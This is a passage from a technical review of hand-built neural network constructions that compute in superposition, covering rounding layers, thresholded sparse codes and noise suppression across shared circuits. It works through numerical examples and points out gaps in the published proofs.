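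Even this small gain disappears once the ReLUs are counted. The layer uses 80,000 ReLUs to correct 20,000 features, while a separate step for each feature would use 40,000. These figures don't contradict a theorem about the limit of large m and d, but at realistic widths the construction is a proof of principle rather than a practical way to build a network.

### Circuits of any polynomial depth

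The main result about deep networks is Theorem 8 of the paper. It concerns Boolean circuits with L layers of m logic gates, where each gate has at most two inputs. ANDs are enough to build all the gates, because the others are weighted sums that include an AND:

f₁ OR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − (f₁ AND f₂)

f₁ XOR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − 2 · (f₁ AND f₂)

One AND layer can therefore represent a whole layer of the circuit. The weighted sums increase the error, by up to a factor of four for an XOR, and the rounding layer that follows removes it. Hänni and colleagues state that alternating the two layers gives a network of depth 2L and width Õ(m^⅔ · s²) that ε-linearly represents the circuit's output. The depth L can be as large as any fixed power of m.

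The result applies only to on/off features, and the circuit must stay sparse, with at most s values on in its input and in each layer. A circuit that applies NOT to thousands of inactive features at once breaks this rule, because all of the results are on. The rounding layer also requires s to be below d^⅓. This condition is easy to meet here because, at a width of m^⅔ · s², it means s must be below m^⅔.

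The theorem also excludes a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs, because each layer uses random connections that have a tiny chance of failing on any given input. Hänni and colleagues show that this chance falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. The total chance of failure across all layers therefore stays negligible if the depth is polynomial in m, but not if it is exponential.

The same addition works over inputs when s is fixed, because there are then fewer than m^s inputs, so some choice of connections is right for all of them. When s grows as a power of m, the number of inputs grows too fast for this argument, and some exceptions may remain. Only the connections are random, so the guarantee also covers an input chosen to cause errors, as long as it was chosen before the connections were drawn.

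The error therefore has the same size after every rounding layer, and only the small chance of an outright failure accumulates with depth.

### Giving every activation vector the same length

Hänni and colleagues design the weights of the AND layers in Theorem 8 for the circuit. Their layer of random Gaussian weights can also take inputs in superposition, but only if all activation vectors have nearly the same length. When both features of a pair are on, the expected read-off of their AND gets smaller as the vector gets longer, so one fixed scaling factor cannot bring it to 1 for vectors of different lengths.

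The length of an input varies with its number of active features n, which can be anything up to s. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, the input's length is about √n. A rounding layer does not remove this variation, because the length of its output also depends on n.

The solution is a small extra network, the norm balancer, which works in two layers:

- A layer of random weights and ReLUs receives the activation vector a. By symmetry, the sum of its outputs is close to a fixed multiple of the length of a, whatever the direction of a.
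- A second layer uses about d ReLUs to approximate a semicircle, the function √(s₀ − y²), where √s₀ is the target length and y is the measured one. The network multiplies the result by a random vector v of length about 1 and adds it to a.

Because v is nearly perpendicular to a, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new squared length of about y² + (s₀ − y²) = s₀. If s₀ = 4 and only one feature is on, a has length 1, and the balancer adds a v of length √3 to bring the total length to about 2. The vector v is also nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, so each read-off changes by only about √(s₀/d).

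The balancer increases the depth of the AND computation from one layer to three. A deep network built from random AND layers and rounding layers would therefore need four layers for each layer of the circuit instead of two.

### How complete the proofs are

In a July 2024 note added to their earlier write-up, *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni describe the later paper as ending with a formal proof that small networks can emulate sparse Boolean circuits of arbitrary depth. The theorem covers only polynomial depth, and its proof is a three-sentence sketch that combines the AND layer with the rounding layer.

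The rounding layer has the more complete proof of the two. The appendix gives the argument in two overlapping versions. One assumes that the rounded values never exceed 1, although the staircase goes up to 2. This doesn't affect the result, because that version already counts every neuron shared with another active feature as an error.

The proof for the targeted AND has larger gaps. If one feature appears in very many of the pairs, Hänni and colleagues split the list of pairs into better-balanced groups, but they only mention the inductive argument that such a split always exists, in a sentence that breaks off. The condition on the incoming error also appears to mistakenly use md instead of m/d, the number of features per neuron. As printed, it would require an error far below 1/√d, which no layer with many more features than neurons can achieve. Two other lemmas, about an alternative AND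 layer that Theorem 8 does not use, are still working notes with reminders to check particular steps.

The proof for the AND layer also has a gap in how it handles noise. It shows that the error on each neuron's input is small, then refers back to the rounding argument for the rest. But the AND neuron is a single ReLU with a bias of −1, which has no flat zone around 1. If exactly one of its features is on, the input after the bias is just noise, and the ReLU lets the positive part through. When only one member of a pair is on, every neuron averaged in the pair's read-off has this problem, so the leaks add up instead of cancelling. With 20,000 features and 10,000 neurons, where the typical noise on a neuron is 0.14, the false reading would be about 0.06, several times the 0.01 expected from interference alone. Replacing the ReLU with a step between 1 and 2 would stop the leak but require one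 more ReLU per neuron.

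## Thresholding the compressed representation between layers

Adler and Shavit prevent leaks of this kind by resetting every neuron to exactly 0 or 1 between layers. Their network computes any chosen list of m ANDs with a width of about √m log m. They first posted the construction in 2024, around the same time as Hänni and colleagues, revised it in February 2026, and presented it at ICLR 2026.

### Features as sets of neurons

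Each feature has a code, a random set of about C log m neurons for some constant C. The network stores each active feature by adding 1 to every neuron in its code, with no negative signs, unlike in the rounding layer. A feature's read-off is the average over its code, which is 1 for an active feature. For an inactive feature, it is the fraction of its code that overlaps with the codes of active features.

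With d = 10,000 neurons and codes of k = 40 neurons, two codes share 0.16 neurons on average. If one feature is on, the readouts of about 85% of the others are exactly 0, and most of the rest are 1/40. The mean squared error is still about 1/d, as the lower bound on cross-talk requires, but it comes from only about 15% of the features.

When two active features share a neuron, its total is 2. Thresholding cuts this to 1, and both features are still read as 1, so the layer does not need a staircase function to handle larger totals.

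### Algorithm Low-Influence-AND

The basic algorithm handles inputs that each enter at most m^¼ of the ANDs. Every AND has its own random set of neurons, called its output channel, where its two inputs meet. Suppose that the layer has to compute f₁ AND f₂ in one channel and f₁ AND f₃ in another. It takes five steps:

1. Decompress: read off every input feature from the d neurons.
2. Route: send each input to all the channels it belongs to. Here f₁ goes to both channels, f₂ only to the first and f₃ only to the second.
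3. Gate: subtract 1 from each neuron's total and apply a ReLU, so that the neurons of the first channel output 1 if f₁ and f₂ are both on and 0 otherwise.
4. Average: take the mean over each channel, which gives one value per AND. A single misfiring neuron changes this value by only 1/k.
5. Compress: write each value to a fresh random code for the next layer.

Steps 1 and 4 each produce a list that may be much longer than d. As in the rounding layer, the designer multiplies the matrix for each of these steps by the matrix for the next step in advance, so the finished network contains only two d × d weight matrices and never computes the lists.

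Adler and Shavit mention later work that found the same kind of channel in small trained networks.

### A threshold made of two ReLUs

To reset a neuron with value x, the network computes

y = ReLU(x − ¼), and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

If x is at most ¼, y is 0 and the result is 0. If x is at least ¾, y is at least ½ and the result is 1. Between ¼ and ¾ the result rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the reset is not exact there, and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.3. Adler and Shavit nevertheless describe this as a cut at ½.

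Thresholding applies two ReLUs in sequence, so it adds depth but keeps the width at d. Like rounding, it has to act on the compressed vector rather than on the m separate features.

### The two sources of noise

The proof separates noise (a), which comes from decompressing the inputs, from noise (b), which comes from overlaps between the output channels.

Noise (a) arises because inactive inputs don't all read 0. A neuron belongs to about mk/d channels and receives two inputs for each. With two features on, an inactive input reads 2k/d on average, so the stray total on a neuron averages about

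(2mk/d) · (2k/d) = 4mk²/d².

Every term is positive, so none of them cancel. If k grows as log m and d as √m log m, the total does not grow with m, and increasing the width by a constant factor makes it as small as required. At d = 10,000 and k = 40, however, the total reaches ¼ with only about 3,900 ANDs, fewer than the number of neurons. The real limit is lower, because every neuron has to stay below ¼.

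The first ReLU, in the gating step, removes noise (a) from neurons that receive no active input, because the bias of −1 takes them well below zero. According to the proof, this ReLU removes noise (a), but neurons that receive exactly one active input leak noise, as in the AND layer of Hänni and colleagues. If the active inputs enter as many ANDs as the algorithm allows, the total leak grows as m^¼. Applying the two-ReLU threshold after the bias fixes this, and Adler and Shavit allow thresholding of any compressed vector.

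Noise (b) has two causes. When an AND is on, all the neurons of its channel fire, which causes small false readings in other channels that share some of those neurons. Two active inputs that belong to different ANDs can also happen to make a neuron fire where their channels overlap. Averaging reduces each stray firing to 1/k of a channel's value, and the compression step then adds up the false readings that land on the same neuron.

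The proof shows that this sum is also below any chosen constant if the layer is wide enough, and claims that the second ReLU, applied after compression, removes it. As printed, that ReLU has no bias and all its inputs are positive or zero, so it changes nothing. The two-ReLU threshold therefore has to remove this sum too.

### Inputs that enter many ANDs

The limit of m^¼ ANDs per input comes from chance overlap between the neurons that different inputs reach. An input that enters m^¼ ANDs reaches about m^¼ · k neurons, so two such inputs share about √m · k²/d neurons by chance. At a width d of √m log m, this overlap is about log m neurons, the size of a single channel. With more ANDs per input, accidental firings would soon outnumber correct ones.

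If both inputs of an AND are above the limit, Adler and Shavit use the universal AND method, which gives each input its own random set of neurons. They use a third method for ANDs with one input above the limit and one below. Each group of ANDs has separate neurons, so the three methods do not interfere with each other.

The third method needs a safeguard for inputs that enter more than √m ANDs. If two of these inputs are active together, they would switch on a constant fraction of the neurons in their part of the network. An extra neuron detects when two are active and sends a large negative signal that sets all the outputs of that part to 0. This does not affect the AND of the two inputs themselves, because another part of the network computes it.

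### Why neither noise nor failures build up

A layer works if, before thresholding, every neuron meant to be 1 is at least ¾ and every neuron meant to be 0 is at most ¼. The threshold then returns exactly the intended vector, so no error carries over to the next layer. The amplification factor g is therefore zero, as with a rounding layer, and the only noise in each layer is the cross-talk it adds.

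The random codes could still overlap too much for some inputs. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the designer therefore tests the layer on every pair of active inputs before the network is used, and draws new random codes if any output is wrong. Failures are rare, so this seldom takes more than one attempt. A layer that passes contains no randomness and is correct on every allowed input.

The designer can also test each layer separately. Each layer's output is exact, so the next layer receives only vectors that its own test covered, provided that the number of active features stays within the limit. A thousand-layer network therefore needs a thousand single-layer tests, and the chance of failure does not grow with depth.

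The number of active inputs mostly determines whether the test is practical. With two active inputs, a million input features form 500 billion pairs. Each run through two 20,000 × 20,000 weight matrices takes 800 million multiplications, so testing one layer directly takes about 4 × 10²⁰ multiplications, or under five days at 10¹⁵ per second. With three active inputs there are 1.7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and the same test would take about 4,000 years. Each layer's failure probability is at most 1/mᶜ, where the designer can choose c, so an untested network is very likely, though not certain, to work.

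### More than two active inputs

The main theorems assume at most two active inputs. That is enough for a chain of layers that only rearrange features, which Adler and Shavit also construct, but not for a deep chain of ANDs. Two active features can turn on at most one AND, so every AND in the next layer is 0. A circuit with several successive layers of ANDs therefore needs at least three active features.

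Most of the construction works for any constant number of active inputs, but the detector neuron can fail when three are active. If two inputs that each appear in more than √m ANDs are active along with a third input, the detector also erases correct outputs involving the third.

To solve this, Adler and Shavit build many sets of two copies of the network and randomly assign each input to one copy in each set. When three inputs are active, any two of them have a one-in-four chance of landing in the same copy without the third, and that copy computes their AND correctly. A detector silences any copy that receives all three, and the network sums the copies' results and caps the sum at 1.

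A million features require about 140 sets of two copies to make it likely that every pair in every triple is isolated at least once. With ten active inputs, the chance of isolating a pair falls to 1 in 512, and the same calculation gives about 65,000 sets. In general, the number of copies grows as s · 2ˢ · log m. Adler and Shavit conclude that the network can still compute in superposition when s is up to about log m, and they list the exponential growth in s as a limitation of their work.

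### When thresholding recovers every feature

Borobia and colleagues give a general condition that doesn't depend on this particular code. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1, no two overlap by more than μ, and at most s features are on. Noise from outside the code changes each read-off by at most ν. Thresholding all the read-offs at ½ then recovers every feature exactly if

sμ + ν < ½.

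Each of the s active features adds at most μ to an inactive feature's readout, so that readout is at most sμ + ν. Each of the other s − 1 active features lowers an active feature's readout by at most μ, so that readout is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ − ν. If sμ + ν < ½, inactive features have readouts below ½ and active features have readouts above it.

For a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.074, so the condition guarantees recovery with up to six active features. With outside noise of 0.1, it guarantees five. But the condition assumes all the overlaps are as large as possible and have the same sign. For randomly chosen active features, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the worst error among a million read-offs reaches ½ only with about 90 active features. Borobia and colleagues prove a version for random inputs in which s can grow as d/log d, even with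 d² features.

They also measured this by drawing new random directions for each trial and counting how often thresholding recovered the whole set of active features. The last column of the table gives the bell-curve estimate, d/(16 ln d), of the point where the typical worst error reaches ½.

| Width d | Features (d²) | Most active features with at least 95% exact recovery | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
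| 128 | 16,384 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 9.2 |

The widest case had only 50 trials, so its figure is approximate. The best cut-off may not be ½. At a width of 256, a cut-off of 0.4 allowed one active feature and 0.6 allowed four. With tens of thousands of inactive features and only a few active ones, the largest error is much more likely to fall on an inactive feature, so a higher cut-off prevents more mistakes than it causes.

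These trials tested only storage, with no computation between layers. The condition determines when the on/off values are recoverable, but a layer of width d cannot threshold the m read-offs one by one. Borobia and colleagues conjecture that a layer of width about d could perform such a reset for nearly d² features when its input is noisy. That layer would have to tolerate d^¼ times as much noise as the rounding layer can. Adler and Shavit avoid the problem by thresholding neurons, using codes that make each neuron's correct value 0 or 1.

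### Exact resetting compared with rounding

When nothing goes wrong, the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues also restores its neurons to their intended values, but its read-offs still have an error of about √(s/d). Thresholding does not remove this kind of error either. At d = 256 with two active features, Borobia and colleagues found exact recovery in at least 95% of trials, although the typical read-off error was 0.088, or √(2/256).

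Hänni and colleagues need every read-off to be accurate to within about 1/√d at their limit of about d^1.5 features. Adler and Shavit allow individual read-offs to be wrong by as much as 1/log m, which is much larger than 1/√d in a wide network, and need only the total on each neuron to stay on the correct side of the ramp. Because their codes are small, each neuron adds up about (m log m)/d read-offs instead of m/√d, and most of those are exactly 0.

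## Keeping unused circuits silent so that noise cannot spread

Rounding and thresholding work because the correct values come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, but many computations have no such list. For example, a circuit that rotates a vector may correctly output any number between −1 and 1, so later layers cannot distinguish a noisy 0.43 from an exact one.

Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore leave the errors inside active circuits uncorrected but stop them from multiplying through the weights of unused circuits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* does this by keeping nearly all the neurons of unused circuits at zero. This takes no extra layers, so T circuits of L layers each fit into one network of L layers.

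### What the circuits have to be like

The circuits are small multilayer perceptrons, each w neurons wide, that do unrelated jobs. The designer takes their weights as given and chooses only how to place them in the large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq make four assumptions:

1. The number of active circuits, z, is much smaller than d/w, the number of circuits that would fit side by side without sharing neurons.
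2. An inactive circuit tolerates noise, so a small error in its activations in one layer does not change its activations in the next.
3. All the neurons of an inactive circuit are at 0.
4. The weights of different circuits in the same layer are uncorrelated.

The first is the usual sparsity condition, and the fourth allows errors from different circuits to add up like the steps of a random walk. The second matters most, and together with the third it requires a negative bias. If a neuron had no bias and small noise gave it an input of −0.02, the opposite noise would give it +0.02, which a ReLU lets through. With a bias of −½, both totals stay below zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge that they leave this bias out of their equations.

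Few circuits tolerate noise in this way on their own, but a designer can usually add this property with two extra neurons per circuit. In *Rotations in Superposition*, these two neurons carry an on-indicator, a value α that is 1 when the circuit is in use and 0 when it is not. The next layer's α is ReLU(2α − ½) − ReLU(2α − 1½). This function is 0 for α below ¼ and 1 for α above ¾, so it is flat at both ends, like the step in the rounding layer. The circuit's other neurons have a negative bias that holds them at zero unless the indicator overcomes it.

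### Placing circuits on shared neurons

The designer first divides the d neurons of a layer into w equal blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which are often on together, therefore never share a network neuron.

Each circuit neuron has copies on S network neurons in its block, and the next layer averages those copies to get the circuit neuron's value. The copying weights are never negative, so an input that should switch a circuit neuron off has the right sign on every copy.

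The example from the discussion of stacked layers has d = 10,000 neurons and T = 10,000 circuits of width w = 10, with z = 3 of them active. Each block then has 1,000 network neurons for 10,000 circuits. If each circuit neuron has five copies, every network neuron serves about 50 circuits.

The circuits can share neurons safely only if no two have more than one network neuron in common within a block. An active circuit can then disturb at most one of the S copies of another circuit's neuron, which moves the average by at most 1/S of the signal. Random placement would satisfy this rule for most pairs of circuits but break it for a few.

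Linsefors and Bushnaq instead place the copies at regular intervals and choose the intervals by their prime factors. With five copies, one circuit might use neurons 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31, seven apart, and another might use 10, 21, 32, 43 and 54, eleven apart. The two circuits share neuron 10. Any other shared neuron would have to be at least 77 positions away, because 77 is the smallest common multiple of 7 and 11, and neither circuit spans that far. The procedure also spreads the circuits fairly evenly, so no neuron is used by many more circuits than the others.

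More copies make the worst disturbance smaller, but there is a limit to how many copies fit. Each circuit takes up S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in a block, and no other circuit may use any of the same pairs. Since a block of d/w neurons has only (d/w)(d/w − 1)/2 pairs,

T · S(S − 1) ≤ (d/w)(d/w − 1).

In the example, this allows at most ten copies of each circuit. The interval procedure can place only about 8,200 circuits with six copies each, so 10,000 circuits can have only five copies each.

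Finally, the designer reshuffles the allocation of neurons at every layer, so that circuits that share a neuron in one layer rarely share one in the next. With five copies, an active circuit shares a neuron with about 250 others, each of which picks up a fifth of its signal. If the same 250 shared a neuron with it again in the next layer, each would return a fifth of what it had picked up, or 1/25 of the signal. These contributions have random directions, so together they would come to about √250/25, or 63% of the signal. After a reshuffle, only about six of the 250 share a neuron with it again, and the returning error is about 10% of the signal.

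### Three sources of error

For circuit t, let aₜ be the correct activations in the previous layer, eₜ the error in the large network's version of them, and Cₜ the circuit's weights. Let Eₜ be the matrix that copies the circuit's neurons onto network neurons, and Uₜ the matrix that averages the copies. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of Eₜ Cₜ Uₜ over all T circuits.

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. The whole layer of ReLUs can therefore be written as a matrix R with a 1 on the diagonal for each open neuron and a 0 for each shut one. Let Rₜ be the same matrix for a network in which circuit t runs alone, without noise. The new error in circuit t is then the sum of three parts:

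- Embedding overlap: Uₜ R times the sum of Eᵤ Cᵤ aᵤ over every circuit u other than t.
- Propagation: Uₜ R times the sum of Eᵤ Cᵤ eᵤ over all circuits u, including t.
- ReLU activation: Uₜ (R − Rₜ) Eₜ Cₜ aₜ.

The overlap error comes from the correct signals of other circuits, so only active circuits cause it. Two circuits share a neuron in a block with probability S²w/d (1 in 40 in the example), and the shared neuron contributes 1/S of the signal. The mean squared contribution is therefore S²w/d × 1/S² = w/d.

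Copying spreads the overlap error over more circuits in smaller amounts, but the number of copies cancels out, so the typical error is unchanged. An inactive circuit receives stray signal from all z active circuits, so its typical error is √(zw/d), or 0.055 in the example. An active circuit receives it from only the other z − 1, so its typical error is √((z − 1)w/d), or 0.045.

The activation error arises when noise turns on a neuron that should be off, or turns off one that should be on. It can be ignored because two outputs of a ReLU never differ by more than their inputs, so the error is never larger than the noise, which is already included in the other two parts. For example, if a neuron should receive −0.1 and noise adds 0.3, it outputs 0.2 instead of 0. If it should receive 0.1 and noise adds −0.3, it outputs 0 instead of 0.1.

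The propagation error is the dangerous one because it contains the weights of all T circuits and, if every neuron were open, would multiply the previous error by √(Tw/d), about 3.2 in the example.

### How the flat side of the ReLU blocks the noise

If a network neuron holds copies only for inactive circuits, then by the second assumption each of those circuits would send it an input of zero or less, even with some noise in the circuit's activations. The copying weights are never negative, so the total is also zero or less. The ReLU therefore outputs exactly 0, and the noise that reached this neuron does not spread.

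This argument is simplest if every circuit has its own negative bias. In the network from *Rotations in Superposition*, each neuron has one bias, which has to outweigh the combined noise of all the circuits that use the neuron. In the example, 50 circuits share a neuron and each contributes an error of about 0.017. Their combined error is about 0.12, which a bias of −½ is enough to outweigh.

Neurons that hold a copy for an active circuit have to stay open because the signal passes through them, and noise passes through with it. The three active circuits use 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer. Every route for old noise runs through these 150 neurons:

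| Noise from | Noise to | Factor per layer | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active circuit | The same circuit | about 1 | 1 |
| Inactive circuits | An active circuit | √(Tw/d) | 3.2 |
| Active circuits | An inactive circuit | √(zw/d) | 0.055 |
| Inactive circuits | An inactive circuit | √(zSTw²/d²) | 0.39 |

Noise can still pass between two inactive circuits at a neuron they both share with an active one. Linsefors and Bushnaq give the factor for this route as √(zTw²/d²), or 0.17. Their approximation counts each open neuron as 1/S of a neuron, and counting it in full multiplies the result by the √S that appears in the table. The factor is below one either way, so noise circulating among the inactive circuits dies out. Without the shut neurons, the factor would be 3.2.

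Most of the noise therefore travels indirectly, from an active circuit into the inactive ones in one layer and back in the next. The return step multiplies the error by 3.2, but that error is always new, because the neurons that are shut off remove nearly all older error.

### The error after each layer

The first layer has only the overlap error. Inactive circuits have an error of about √(zw/d), and it stays that size in every later layer because their neurons restart from zero each time.

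For an active circuit, the second layer brings the first noise back from the inactive ones. Its size is the inactive error multiplied by the return factor:

√(zw/d) × √(Tw/d) = √(zTw²/d²).

Each later layer adds a new error of the same size. An active circuit passes its own old errors on at about their previous size, and since the errors are independent, their squares add up. After layer l the total is

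√((l − 1)zTw²/d²).

This is the recurrence for independent errors with an amplification factor of one and a fresh error of √(zTw²/d²) per layer. In the example that fresh error is 0.17, and the table compares the result with that of a network without suppression.

| Layer | Inactive circuit | Active circuit | Typical error without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
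| 3 | 0.055 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.52 | about 1,700 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.75 | over 100 million |

From layer 2 onwards, the column for active circuits uses only the largest term. Including the overlap between active circuits raises the figure to 0.18 at layer 2 and 0.54 at layer 10. The error reaches the size of the signal at about layer 35, whereas the network without suppression fails at layer 4.

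Suppression makes no difference at layer 2, because the noise in the inactive circuits there is newly created, but it starts to help at layer 3. The error in an active circuit nearly quadruples between the first layer and the second, then grows by 41%, 22% and progressively smaller percentages. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore predict that the largest errors first appear at layer 2.

Silencing the unused circuits gives square-root error growth only if the active circuits do not amplify their own errors. The construction also does nothing to reduce error in the active circuits, so a deep enough network will fail. Occasional rounding layers could correct errors in circuits with on/off activations, but not in circuits that compute continuous values.

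### The worst input

The estimates so far are averages, but the neurons must stay shut even in the inactive circuit that receives the most noise. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron in each block with all z active circuits receives an error of up to z/S, or 0.6 in the example. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore require S to be large compared with z.

With five copies, about 710 of the 10,000 circuits have one active neighbour on a given input and pick up an error of 0.2. About 18 have two active neighbours and pick up 0.4. An on-indicator that is flat only up to ¼ would partly switch on these 18 circuits, violating the assumption that inactive circuits stay silent. Even with ten copies, the most the counting limit allows, about ten circuits would share neurons with all three active ones and receive 0.3, which is still above ¼.

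The second kind of worst case is an unlucky sum of many small errors in an active circuit. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat every combination of z active circuits as a separate input and the error of each active circuit on it as a draw from a bell curve. There are about Tᶻ such inputs, and the largest of n draws is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so the logarithm contributes a factor of about z log T to the square of the error. For the error to be small on every input, the quantity

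z² log(T) · Tw²/d²

has to be small. In the example it is 9 × 9.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.83. Its square root, 0.91, is the worst error as a fraction of the signal.

This formula leaves out constants and depth. Restoring the factor of 2 and counting all 500 billion combinations of input and active circuit makes the largest error at layer 2 about 7.3 times the typical one, or 1.27, so some inputs would lose the signal there. The errors are not fully independent, because the circuits are placed the same way for every input, but Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that the errors on different inputs have little in common when z is much smaller than T.

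### How many circuits fit

Solving the worst-case condition for T, and ignoring constants and logarithms, gives the capacity of the network:

T ≈ d²/(z²w²).

Each circuit has w² weights per layer and the network has d², so the circuits together must have fewer than 1/z² as many weights as the network. Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in its first version, with z in place of z². The extra factor of z comes from requiring that no input fails. If only the typical error has to be small, the first version's limit of d²/(zw²) circuits applies.

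Apollo Research argues that other constructions cannot do much better, because the weights can hold only a limited number of bits. Adler and Shavit use the same kind of argument for ANDs. Apollo Research's argument treats the circuits as independent. If some circuits use the outputs of others, a full description must also include the connections between them, and Linsefors and Bushnaq say that the result may not carry over directly. Circuits whose width varies from layer to layer should not be a problem.

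In the example, the formula gives about 111,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 without sharing. Linsefors and Bushnaq's corresponding estimate for a network that only stores the circuits' activations, without doing any computation, is about 10¹⁷.

As with the rounding layer, however, logarithms and constants remove most of the gain at this width. Including the factor log T reduces 111,000 to about 12,000. If the error at layer 2 has to stay below half the signal on every input, the limit is only about 1,900 circuits by the same bell-curve estimate, less than twice as many as without sharing neurons. At layer 10 the limit is below 300, so it would be better to give each circuit its own neurons. A network that may fail on rare inputs can hold more circuits. The typical error at layer 2 stays below ½ with up to about 83,000, although with that many the inactive circuits would hardly stay silent.

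### Flat steps from neurons that are on

Very few neurons fire in this construction, at most 1.5% in the example, because only active circuits are supposed to switch any on. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that about 20% of the neurons in the MLP layers of the language model GPT-2 are on at a time. This does not rule out noise suppression in GPT-2, because suppressing noise does not require the low activity of this particular design.

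What stops the noise is a flat response, and two neurons that are both on can produce one. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is another two-ReLU step, and above 1 it is flat although both neurons are on. Raising x from 1.5 to 1.6 raises both outputs by 0.1 and leaves the difference at 1. A network could assign circuit neurons to pairs like this instead of to single ReLUs, and could combine several kinds of pair in one layer. Half the neurons could then be on while almost no noise gets through.

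Each pair takes two neurons instead of one. Linsefors and Bushnaq think this may not be wasteful, since a circuit might need fewer pairs than single ReLUs if f suits its computation better. How often neurons fire is therefore poor evidence about whether a network suppresses interference. It would be better to measure how much each neuron, or each combination of neurons that the next layer reads, responds to a small change in its input.

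### Why each circuit should use few neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq make a firmer prediction about how many neurons each circuit uses. Any neuron that transmits a circuit's signal also transmits noise, so the active circuits' neurons always let noise through. Noise among the inactive circuits dies out only if the share of the layer's neurons that let noise through, multiplied by Tw/d, is less than one.

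In the example, Tw/d is 10, so fewer than 10% of the neurons may be open. With three active circuits, each can use at most about 3% of the layer, and the construction uses 0.5%. If the network were ten times as crowded, the limit would fall to about 0.3% per circuit. A circuit that spread its work over half the neurons would open half the layer and push the factor back above two.

Linsefors expects something close to this in basically any network that computes in superposition over several layers. She and Bushnaq call the prediction tentative, though the results of her preliminary training experiment agree with it. A network that did otherwise would need a different kind of noise reduction, which they consider hard to build from MLP layers alone. They have not examined whether other parts of a language model could do it, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the activation vector, or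 the softmax function in attention.

The network of Hänni and colleagues only partly fits the prediction. Their AND layer with random Gaussian weights uses every neuron for every pair of features, but the rounding layer after it, which removes the noise, connects each feature to only about √(d/s) neurons. A network that alternated computing layers with noise-removing layers could therefore have dense circuits in the computing layers and sparse ones in the others, so finding a dense layer would not refute the idea that the network as a whole suppresses noise.

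### Switching circuits off from outside

With an on-indicator, each circuit must silence itself, which fails if the indicator is too noisy. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Alex Gibson, 2025) describes a network that instead turns off the unused neurons directly and has no error, provided that exactly one circuit is active.

Each layer of the network is divided into blocks as wide as one circuit, and each circuit is assigned a pair of blocks. The input contains the circuit's starting values, which go into the first block of the pair, and a code that identifies both blocks. The code adds a very large negative bias to every block in the next layer except the pair's second block, so no other block can fire. The weights between the two blocks compute the circuit's first layer. The next step sends the result back to the first block in the same way, and the values alternate between the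 two blocks until the circuit is finished.

The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of blocks, so this design's capacity also grows quadratically. The unused circuits' weights are still present, as in the construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq, but they receive no noise because the neurons are shut. The code that identifies the blocks takes up part of the width, and extra layers are needed to move the input into its first block and the output to a fixed place.

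Gibson looks for exact solutions because a network can amplify small errors by large factors, which makes it hard to get concrete numbers from any theory that tolerates noise in the middle layers. This exactness limits the construction to one active circuit. With two active, the command that leaves one circuit's block open would shut the other's, and Gibson says the construction does not extend directly to this case.

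## Hand-built deep networks and the errors measured in them

Linsefors and Bushnaq's prediction of square-root growth for active circuits depends on the unused neurons staying off. To test whether those neurons do stay off, the two researchers set the weights of a deep network by hand and measured its errors, publishing the results as *Rotations in Superposition* on 15 December 2025. Soon afterwards Alex Gibson, who had questioned the design in the comments, posted the ping-pong network, which is meant to have no errors.

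### Why rounding does not suit a continuous value

The test circuits carry two coordinates that can each take any value between −1 and 1, so rounding to whole numbers would destroy them. Rounding to a finer grid can add as much error as it removes, unless every correct value lies on the grid. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, for example, rounding removes errors smaller than 0.05, but it also moves a correct value that lies between two points by up to 0.05. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that they would have to restrict the rotation angles to a fixed set before a layer could correct the coordinates. With twelve allowed directions, for instance, neighbouring points on the unit circle are 0.52 apart, and a correcting layer could remove errors of up to about 0.26.

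They left out such layers, partly because of this restriction and partly because of the extra depth, so noise that reaches an active circuit stays there.

### Circuits that rotate a vector

Each small circuit receives a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotates it five times, once per layer, by the same angle. The angle is chosen at random for each circuit. A rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't change the size of an error already in the vector.

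That is harmless in an active circuit but not in an idle one, which has to ignore small noise. A plain rotation turns a tiny stray vector just as it turns a full-sized one. Linsefors and Bushnaq started with plain rotations, noticed this problem, and made each rotation depend on the circuit's on-indicator α. If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

new coordinate = ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

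When α is 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. When α is 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for any small r. Each circuit uses four neurons, one for each of the two coordinates and two for the step function that holds the on/off value α at 0 or 1.

The indicators broke the theory's assumption that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated. Every circuit adds 2α to its coordinates, so the weights of all the circuits share a common part, and stray signals passing through it would have the same sign and add up. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split the weights in two. The part that differs between circuits goes into the large network as before. The common part has its own matrix, with small negative entries that make the stray contributions average to zero.

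### Fitting 557 circuits into 1,000 neurons

The large network has d = 1,000 neurons per layer, in four blocks of 250. Each circuit neuron has S = 6 copies, and the network holds T = 557 circuits, the most that the interval procedure can place at these sizes. Together the circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, a little over twice as many as the network. The capacity formula d²/w², which ignores constants and logarithms, gives 62,500 circuits.

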